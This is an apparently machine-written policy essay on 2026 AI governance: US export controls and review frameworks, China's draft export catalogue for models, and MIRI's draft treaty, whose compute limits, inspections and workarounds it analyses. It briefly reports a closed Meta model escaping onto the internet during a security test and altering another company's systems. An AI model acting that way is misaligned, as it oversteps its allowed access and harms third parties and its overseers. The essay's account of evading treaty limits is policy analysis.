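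By 1 July the US government had lifted the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said the directive followed a report by Amazon researchers. Fable 5 returned gradually, and Anthropic could offer Mythos 5 to American organisations.

The directive took effect almost immediately. One letter cut off access to Fable 5 for hundreds of millions of people, because they all depended on Anthropic's service. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 about six weeks later. A similar order to Moonshot after that date could have closed Moonshot's own service, but not the copies that other people were running.

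### The dispute over reviewing open weights

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of "covered frontier models" before release, according to Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order*. The order left the details to officials, who were still working them out when K3 appeared. Lawfare reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions were "on the table", and there was also a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

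The industry replied on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Anthropic did not. Kommersant counts more than 270 signatories. The signatories conceded that developers can't control weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. They still opposed prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find faults in a model they can inspect. They added that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

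The argument about defenders has some support, since Hugging Face had turned to open-weight models that month to investigate the attack on its servers. The signatories' preference for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" is harder to defend for open weights. A company can wait for evidence that a closed model causes harm and then act, but by the time an open-weight model has demonstrably caused harm, people who want to misuse it may already have a copy.

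Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, also criticized K3. ICLE's *Open Models, Closed Minds* reports that Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models, a claim the paper disputes. If Ball is right, open releases spread existing capabilities but slow the development of new ones. A government that mainly feared the next generation of models would therefore have a reason to tolerate them.

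On 4 August officials showed the review framework to selected companies. The White House had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini's *Baffling* (2026), so most public information about it comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covered only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework also stated that it did not restrict open models after release. Developers could hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, but officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

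The exclusion may not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* the next day that officials had told the industry they were considering reviews of open-weight models too.

MacCarthy agrees with the industry that banning all open models would be a terrible idea, but he sees no reason to exempt them from safety testing. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the framework as reported, releasing the weights would have exempted the new model from a review that would otherwise have applied.

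Reviewing an open model before release can be useful even though users can remove its safeguards within minutes. The review can also measure what the model does without safeguards, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss, and the developer can still decide not to publish. To the common objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless, MacCarthy replies that people can get around a closed model's safeguards too, through distillation or fine-tuning. This is a weaker reply, because a closed developer can watch for such attempts and close accounts. The reported framework covers only models that the government could later have switched off, as it did in June.

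An American review would have no authority over a developer in Beijing, but Chinese models can still be tested. The British and American institutes tested K3 shortly before its weights were published, although they had no power to stop the release.

A law requiring permission to publish weights would also raise a free-speech question in the United States. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption code. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it didn't decide whether the licensing rules were valid. Nobody reads billions of weights the way programmers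 read source code to learn how something works, so the government could argue that it was regulating what a file does rather than what it expresses. A publisher could answer that researchers do study weights. Requiring a licence to publish a research paper would be much harder to defend, so even a valid control on weights might leave the methods public.

### China's draft catalogue

China's government has more power to stop a release, and *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, August 2026) asked why it hadn't. Open releases had brought Chinese companies foreign users, investors and recruits. They also suited companies without enough chips to serve many customers while training the next model. Webster doubted that the Communist Party feared dissidents with private models, because they would still have to reach the public through closely monitored platforms. He thought cyberattacks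 on Chinese interests were more likely to change the policy.

Since June, China's Ministry of Commerce had been discussing possible export controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models in China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026).

On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's export-control catalogue. Of the 23 that concern AI, the draft would ban the export of six and require a licence for the other 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

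One entry covers the core technology of advanced large models, which includes the weights, important intermediate versions, source code, architecture and training techniques. ChinaTalk reports that a model needs to meet only one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on public evaluations, which may measure overall performance, a specialised ability, safety, training efficiency or how much people use it.

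The compute threshold is the same as in the abandoned American rule. No released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October, when the largest had been trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Chinese developers would reach the threshold in about a year if they had the chips and their training compute grew fivefold annually, the rate Epoch AI finds at the frontier.

Four models, including K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, had more than two trillion parameters. Developers could avoid this threshold by building smaller models. Size is also a poor guide to danger. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, yet it is well below the threshold.

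The top-ten condition could cover such a model, and unlike a fixed compute threshold, it adjusts automatically as models improve. But it is vague, because the draft names no ranking organisation and rankings often disagree. It also measures a model against its competitors, so a model with a dangerous ability could leave the controlled group simply because ten others had become better.

Other entries depend on a model's training data or purpose. The draft would ban exports of models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", with some exceptions. It would also ban exports of AI that generates and alters malicious code for use against sensitive systems, but only restrict AI-assisted searches for software flaws, which defenders also need.

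IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the Ministry of Commerce's explanation of the proposal to add AI and other technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The ministry would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. Future open-source releases would get automatic licences, so a company could essentially export as soon as it filed. A developer would not need an export licence to let foreigners use a restricted model through an app or programming interface. Installing the model on a customer's servers abroad would count as an export, but installing it on the developer's own overseas cloud could qualify for an automatic licence.

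K3 would therefore stay exempt despite its size, and its successor would need a licence, which Moonshot would get on filing. If officials apply the draft as the ministry describes it, they will not stop ordinary open releases, but they will know about each one in advance and have a legal procedure that they could later tighten. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said it was unclear what the fast process would mean in practice. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear that it can stop the supply of models, though it is not doing so.

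Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies, including any started but not completed by 16 October. Licensing technology for use abroad is one of the four kinds of export that require registration. The form also covers exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. Registration is not a request for permission. The public consultation closed on 15 November, and two days later Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the catalogue itself as a draft.

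A rule that exempts past releases can encourage the releases it is meant to control. ChinaTalk notes that developers have a reason to publish large models before the final rule takes effect, since nobody will need a licence for weights that are already public.

### What developers did before the rule was final

Some Chinese developers became more cautious instead. Besides the weakened models from Tencent and Moonshot, Ding and Anderson point to Alibaba, which withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model even though Qwen had been one of the most downloaded open-weight families in the world. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become advanced enough to do harm.

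The timing suggests the draft had some influence, but it was not the only cause. Two months before the draft appeared, Z.ai had already delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for a security review. Alibaba also has a commercial reason to keep its best model closed, since this prevents competitors from offering it at a lower price.

Developers can reduce a model's ability to help with attacks by leaving material about attacks out of its training data. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, called this cheap and effective but "not perfect". It should be harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because a user has to supply the missing knowledge rather than just remove a learned behavior. Fine-tuning can still supply some of that knowledge.

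None of these decisions changes GLM-5.3 or K3, so removing a new model's hacking ability mainly helps if the model would otherwise have been better at hacking than those already available.

### What the law can reach

The American and Chinese measures treat closed models, new open releases and old weights differently:

| Measure | Closed models | New open-weight releases | Weights already public |
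|---|---|---|---|
| US rule of January 2025, never enforced | licence to export weights above 10^26 FLOP | exempt | exempt |
| US directive of June 2026, since lifted | licence for foreign access to two models | not covered | not covered |
| US review framework of August 2026, as reported | voluntary review before release | excluded | not restricted |
| China's draft of October 2026 | licence to transfer the most advanced weights abroad; online access exempt | automatic licence for the most advanced models | exempt |

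Before a release, the government knows which company has the model file, and that company has offices, staff and customers to lose. To comply, the company only has to refrain from publishing the file. After a release, the law mostly reaches hosts, cloud providers and users, as the LLaMA takedowns showed. Khawam makes the same distinction, arguing that export controls can work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

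Exempting old weights therefore gives up little control, because a rule that covered K3 would not have removed the copies that foreigners already had. A government could still restrict commercial hosting of an old model that proved dangerous, though neither the Chinese draft nor the reported American framework does so.

### If both governments stopped open releases

Chinese and American companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so the two governments could greatly reduce the supply by acting together. China would have to refuse some of the licences it now proposes to grant automatically. The United States would have to require licences for a kind of release it has deliberately exempted, and defend the requirement in court.

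Companies elsewhere would remain free to publish. In March 2026 Nvidia announced the Nemotron Coalition, a group that shares data, research and computing resources to build open frontier models. Its members include Mistral of France and Sarvam of India as well as American companies, according to Shivam. In 2024 NTIA listed South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland among the economies that actively supported open models.

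These companies would not need an extraordinary amount of computing power to match today's Chinese models. Training with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, as much as the largest of those models used, would take 16,000 H100s about five weeks. At the $3 per GPU-hour that Karpathy paid, the rent would be about $42 million, not counting experiments and staff. A company with the chips might still lack the skill or training data to do as well as Moonshot, but it could start from K3.

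The US government could make this harder through its control of chips. Countries other than the US and China had only about a tenth of the computing power in the supercomputers Pilz and colleagues counted, and many of their chips are American designs that need export licences. Nvidia would probably oppose such a policy because it benefits when more companies train and run their own models. A stolen or leaked closed model could also put near-frontier weights back into circulation, as happened with LLaMA.

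Joint controls would therefore be more likely to slow the supply of new open-weight models than to end it. Open-weight models would fall further behind closed ones, but those already published would remain as capable as before.

If only one government limited open releases, many users would switch to the other country's models, so each government has a reason to wait for the other. MacCarthy suggests that the United States could break this deadlock by requiring all models, foreign and domestic, to meet its safety rules before they can enter its market. In his view, exempting open models from review gives up that leverage. According to KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026), the two governments were already making progress in talks on AI safety and on a system for notifying each other of dangerous incidents when China published its draft.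 Notification would be easier to agree on than a joint limit on open releases, because neither country would have to give up users for it.

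## A draft treaty to halt AI development: what it can do about what is already public

Joint controls on open-weight releases would still let companies train stronger models in private. In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty that would stop that training as well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains 15 articles, most with a commentary. Many of its limits are numerical, so readers can calculate how they would apply to models like DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, whose weights are already public.

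### What the draft would prohibit

The draft is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI so much more capable than people that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. MIRI would prefer to prohibit models according to what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft therefore limits computing:

| Activity | Rule |
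|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 FLOP | no permission needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | advance report, and approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | prohibited |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, with more than 10^23 FLOP | prohibited |
| Owning a cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents | only in a declared and monitored facility |

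A new Coalition Technical Body would administer the limits and could change them, but the United States and China could each veto its decisions. Countries would have 120 days to declare their large clusters and move the chips to facilities that inspectors can reach. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to a well-funded university lab's cluster, so the rule would affect very few private owners.

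Chips in the declared facilities could keep running existing models. Inspectors would use cameras and power measurements to watch for prohibited training. They could require slow connections between chips, because training with current methods needs much more communication between them than inference does. The draft also requires monitoring of chip factories and restricts research into better training methods and chips.

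### Models and papers that already exist

By MIRI's figures, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10^24. The treaty would prohibit repeating either training run but would let people keep the copies they have. MIRI estimates that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. According to the commentary, the weights of many of these models will be public, and "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them".

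None of the 15 articles requires anyone to delete a model or forbids hosting or downloading one. The articles also do not expressly stop a company from publishing the weights of a closed model it trained before the treaty. Other governments could object that such a release would "materially advance" the world towards superintelligence, which the first article forbids, but the draft does not settle whether it would. A separate list of preparatory steps suggests that the United States and China should agree on standards for open weights to address risks such as biological weapons, but the articles contain no corresponding provision.

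The draft places restrictions on "improvements" to training methods and forbids countries to help with prohibited research, including by teaching or publishing it, but it does not propose to classify the existing literature. Inspectors would allow training runs above 10^22 FLOP to use only techniques on an approved list, which would presumably consist of widely known methods.

MIRI concentrates instead on what people could do to an old model. The limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training is meant to prevent large improvements like the one DeepSeek made when it turned V3 into R1. It is hard to tell whether the limit would have stopped that project. DeepSeek used about 46,000 chip-hours on R1 itself, which comes to roughly 7 × 10^22 FLOP at 4 × 10^14 operations a second, just under the limit. Epoch AI's estimate that R1 took a fifth more computing than V3 implies nearly ten times that amount,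 which is over the limit. Either way, DeepSeek would have needed the inspectors' approval.

Small changes would need no approval. Stanford's Alpaca team used less than 1% of 10^22 FLOP to fine-tune LLaMA, and removing a model's refusals also takes little compute. The draft also doesn't specify whether several small training runs on the same model count as one. If they don't, a group could keep each run below the limit and still change the model a great deal.

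### How long the training limits would hold

If a capability takes *C* FLOP today, and better methods reduce the amount by a factor of *r* each year, it comes under a fixed limit *L* after

t = ln(C/L) / ln(r) years.

For R1, *C* is 4 × 10^24 FLOP. With *r* = 3, the rate MIRI uses, the compute needed to match R1 falls below the prohibition threshold of 10^24 FLOP after ln(4)/ln(3) = 1.26 years, or about 15 months. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so on this calculation a developer could have matched it within the limit by the spring of 2026. The compute needed falls below 10^22 FLOP, the threshold under which nobody has to ask permission, after about five and a half years, in the middle of 2030.

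Estimates of algorithmic progress vary so much that the dates could be very different:

| Yearly fall in compute | R1 under 10^24 | R1 under 10^22 | Grok 4 under 10^24 | Grok 4 under 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 2.9 years | 12.7 years | 13.2 years | 23 years |
| 3-fold | 15 months | 5.5 years | 5.7 years | 9.8 years |
| 60-fold | 4 months | 18 months | 18 months | 2.6 years |

These dates are based on the assumption that researchers carry on as before. If methods stayed the same, the limit on hardware would seriously hinder retraining. Sixteen H100s, each doing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would take about 20 years to complete a training run the size of R1's. MIRI assumes that the chips use 8-bit numbers and run about two and a half times as fast, in which case the run would still take eight years.

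Larger clusters could do the run much sooner, so the treaty depends on finding them. MIRI expects to register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, because satellites can see the buildings and their power lines. It expects to need two years for the smallest ones:

| H100s in the cluster | When MIRI expects to have registered it | R1-scale run, today's methods | Same capability after three years of threefold progress |
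|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | day 1 | 12 days | 10 hours |
| 1,000 | day 10 | 4 months | 4 days |
| 100 | day 100 | 3.2 years | 6 weeks |
| 16 | year 2 | 20 years | 9 months |

MIRI believes that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and one million H100s to China. If the authorities there failed to find 1,000 of these chips, or 1% of the lower estimate, someone who gathered them in one place could repeat R1's training in four months.

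MIRI considered destroying the world's AI chips and closing the factories. A country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild them. MIRI decided against this because people would also be unable to use existing models, and it thinks monitoring can work. Keeping the chips and factories shortens the time other countries would have to respond to a violation. Since the treaty leaves the old papers and weights in circulation, that time depends mostly on chips and on people who know how to use them.

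### Running a downloaded model

Sixteen chips would need 20 years to train R1, but they can run Kimi K3, a much larger model, today. K3's files total 1.56 terabytes and fit on 12 H200s, which are about as fast as H100s but have more memory.

Whether people could own 16 H200s without declaring them depends on which version of the treaty governments adopted. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues superintelligence would cause human extinction. This draft measures clusters only by speed, so 16 H200s would be just within its limit. MIRI's similar November draft also caps memory at 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 ordinary H100s. A set of 16 H200s would exceed that cap, which is too low to hold K3's files.

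MIRI included the memory cap to make it harder to train one model across many small clusters, and its effect on K3 seems unintended. The cap would also be easy to get around. Rounding K3's weights from 4 bits to 3 would shrink the files to about 1.17 terabytes, with some loss of quality. An owner could also keep part of the model in ordinary computer memory, which the cap doesn't count, and accept slower answers. And GLM-5.3, which came close to Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits, needs only three H100s.

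A company or government could openly run thousands of copies of K3 in a declared data centre, because the draft protects the use of existing models. The treaty would therefore do very little for a country that mainly fears cyberattacks with GLM-5.3, but much more for one that fears models companies have yet to train.

### Why the draft restricts new research rather than old

The last column of the cluster table explains most of MIRI's reasoning. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, then after three years the time that 16 H100s need to match R1 would fall from 20 years to nine months. Governments can't take back the methods used to train R1, but if they could stop people from finding better ones, matching R1 would continue to take as much compute as it does now.

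MIRI argues that without restrictions on research, inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which MIRI considers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Steady progress would at least give some warning, but a single discovery might not. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Someone might also find an entirely different way to build AI that needs so few chips that limiting them would hardly matter.

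The draft restricts research that would "dramatically reduce" the computing needed for general-purpose AI, or significantly raise its abilities towards superintelligence. This wording covers an advance like the transformer better than the steady progress that MIRI also wants to stop. Most of the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested individually reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two, and a researcher could plausibly argue that none of them was dramatic. The text from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would cover these small improvements because it restricts any improvement in capability or efficiency. It also restricts training methods designed for consumer hardware and all research on kinds of AI other than machine learning, so it would cover a great deal of harmless work too.

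People could still get better results from old weights without training them, for example by finding better prompts. MIRI therefore wants the Coalition Technical Body to track such discoveries. If one of them made K3 dangerous, the body could tighten the limits on training and chips, but people would still have K3.

### Checking that nobody does the research

In a June 2026 study, Scher, who helped write the draft treaty, examined how governments could check that others were obeying a research ban. The study lists 28 possible measures, from whistleblower rewards to automatic review of computer code, and finds that some need much more development before anyone could use them.

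Small experiments would be difficult to police. About half of the innovations that Barnett examined needed no more than eight H100s, and the draft lets anyone own 16 without declaring them. But a group that discovers something on eight chips needs many more to build a powerful model with it, and under the treaty most large clusters would have inspectors. Scher proposes that these inspectors review the code of training runs for unpublished methods. A new method would be evidence of illegal research, and the group could not use it on those chips. The check fails if the group has a large cluster that inspectors don't know about, and Scher calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge.

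Inspectors could also monitor AI researchers. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Far fewer may be essential. David Luan, who led Amazon's research on general AI, said he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model with a huge computing budget. Governments could interview such researchers, track where they work and offer asylum to those who report violations. Scher suggests paying informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does. The SEC gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

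Most researchers would probably stop if their work became a crime. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If a tenth of the effort produced a tenth of the progress on a logarithmic scale, the computing needed to train a model of a given capability would fall by a factor of about 1.12 a year instead of 3. Training a model as capable as R1 would then take more than 12 years to come under 10^24 FLOP, instead of 15 months. Nobody knows whether progress and effort are related in this way. The researchers who continued might be unusually able, or have AI systems to help them.

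Scher also considers the "non-proliferation of AI algorithms and data", which means securing what leading companies know but haven't published. If they kept their methods secret, outsiders would have only what they could learn from open-source work, which Scher puts at perhaps several months behind the frontier. This would delay a covert project at first, but it wouldn't continue to assure other governments that the project had stayed behind. Training data and practice tasks are large and could be guarded like other valuable files, but a training method is often small enough for an employee to remember and take to another job. Even without such a leak, DeepSeek published a method that worked about as well as the one behind o1.

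### Released models that can do research

A ban on AI research relies on few people being able to do it. AI systems could undermine this, because anyone with the weights can make more copies. Scher expects that AI systems may do much or even all AI research by the time a treaty takes effect. A covert project would then need only chips, and would not have to recruit experts who might talk to a journalist or a foreign government.

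Scher proposes preventing anyone from building models that can do prohibited AI research, and preventing the weights of any that exist from spreading. A treaty might, for instance, limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require low scores on tests of AI research. Neither measure helps with weights that are already public. Filters could scan users' conversations with a model for prohibited research, and chips could block models that are not on an approved list, but both would work only on monitored chips. Scher notes that the nearest precedent, the locks that media companies put on digital films and music, has a poor record.

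In August 2025 MIRI judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to advance research substantially by themselves. It warned that if governments waited too long, they would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. K3, a public model that Moonshot says did part of the work on its own development, makes that warning more urgent. K3 may not be able to do research without people, but it can do useful parts of it, and a treaty signed now would have to deal with that.

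A covert group would still need computing power for experiments. Nobody has publicly established that a shortage of chips is the main limit on frontier research, but if it is, a thousand copies of K3 would mostly produce ideas the group could not test.

### Freedom, surveillance and countries outside

A treaty that makes some research illegal would restrict scientific freedom. MIRI calls such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but defends them as necessary. The draft exempts work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, as long as the work doesn't advance general abilities. The boundary would often be unclear, because a method that improves a medical model may also improve a general one.

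There is a precedent in American law. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the law violates freedom of speech. A ban on AI research would raise the same question and affect far more people.

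Monitoring researchers and data centres could also give governments new means of repression. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that the present course is worse, since it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This argument will persuade only those who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Scher is more willing to discuss the danger from the inspections, and warns that a government could misuse some of them to persecute opponents or suppress legitimate science. This risk is small for whistleblower programmes but large for software that records everything a researcher does on a computer.

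The inspections may also be too weak to catch violations by the countries that matter most, the United States and China. Any country could request an inspection of a suspected site in another country, which would have to open the site within 24 hours. But both the United States and China would have to consent to the request, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratories. The version of the treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would instead let a majority of a 15-member council approve the inspection. MIRI gives each country a veto because it believes neither would join otherwise, and it relies on their intelligence services to watch each other.

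Other countries could refuse to sign. MIRI expects that the United States and China together could persuade almost all of them, and under the draft, members would deny chips and chip-making equipment to the rest. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. MIRI included these measures because it considers deterrence essential. Most countries have kept to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea withdrew and built a bomb despite sanctions.

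A country outside the AI treaty would start with more than North Korea did, because it could download K3 and all the published papers. To go further, it would need chips that the members refused to sell. As of mid-2025, MIRI did not think the United States or China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to any of this. It proposes that they begin with hotlines and information sharing.

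### How such a treaty would end

Finke, in a July 2026 study of how such agreements might end, assumes a limit on computing similar to MIRI's but no ban on research, and accepts that AI would continue to improve under it. Finke recommends a first term of five years. If training became three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP at the end of that term would achieve as much as one of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today, about half of what Grok 4 took. After the two-year extension Finke suggests, it would match a run more than four times the size of Grok 4's. A limit without a research ban would therefore delay stronger models, but the treaty would allow them by the end of the extended term.

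Finke looked at earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly set out how a single country could leave. For AI, Finke recommends that the members create an organisation to work out when they can safely raise the limits. If they can't agree on its proposals within five years, they could extend the treaty or let it lapse.

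One possible test is whether existing AI systems, which people would still be using, cause less harm over time. Finke mentions a database that lists 370 incidents for 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. But someone who wanted to prolong the treaty could cause incidents on purpose. A period with few incidents would also be weak evidence about stronger models, since nobody would have been allowed to build them.

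MIRI's draft has no end date. It would remain in force until researchers had solved safety problems successfully for years, among other conditions.

The two proposals also differ on how a country could withdraw early. Finke wants to let a member withdraw at four months' notice if a country outside the treaty is about to catch up. If there were no such country, Finke would omit the right to withdraw. Published papers and weights make such a country more likely, and so make that right harder to omit.

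MIRI's draft requires a country to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing and, in that time, to give up or disable all its covered clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. These terms are meant to deter governments from leaving to compete with a rival, and few would leave for that reason. The departing country must also satisfy the others that it will be unable to train or even "deploy" dangerous systems, including any above the treaty's thresholds. R1 is above those thresholds, and its weights, rounded to 4 bits, take up about 336 gigabytes, which five H100s can hold. The draft requires the removal only of clusters larger than 16 H100s, so a country could give up everything on the list and still run R1 on the chips it kept.
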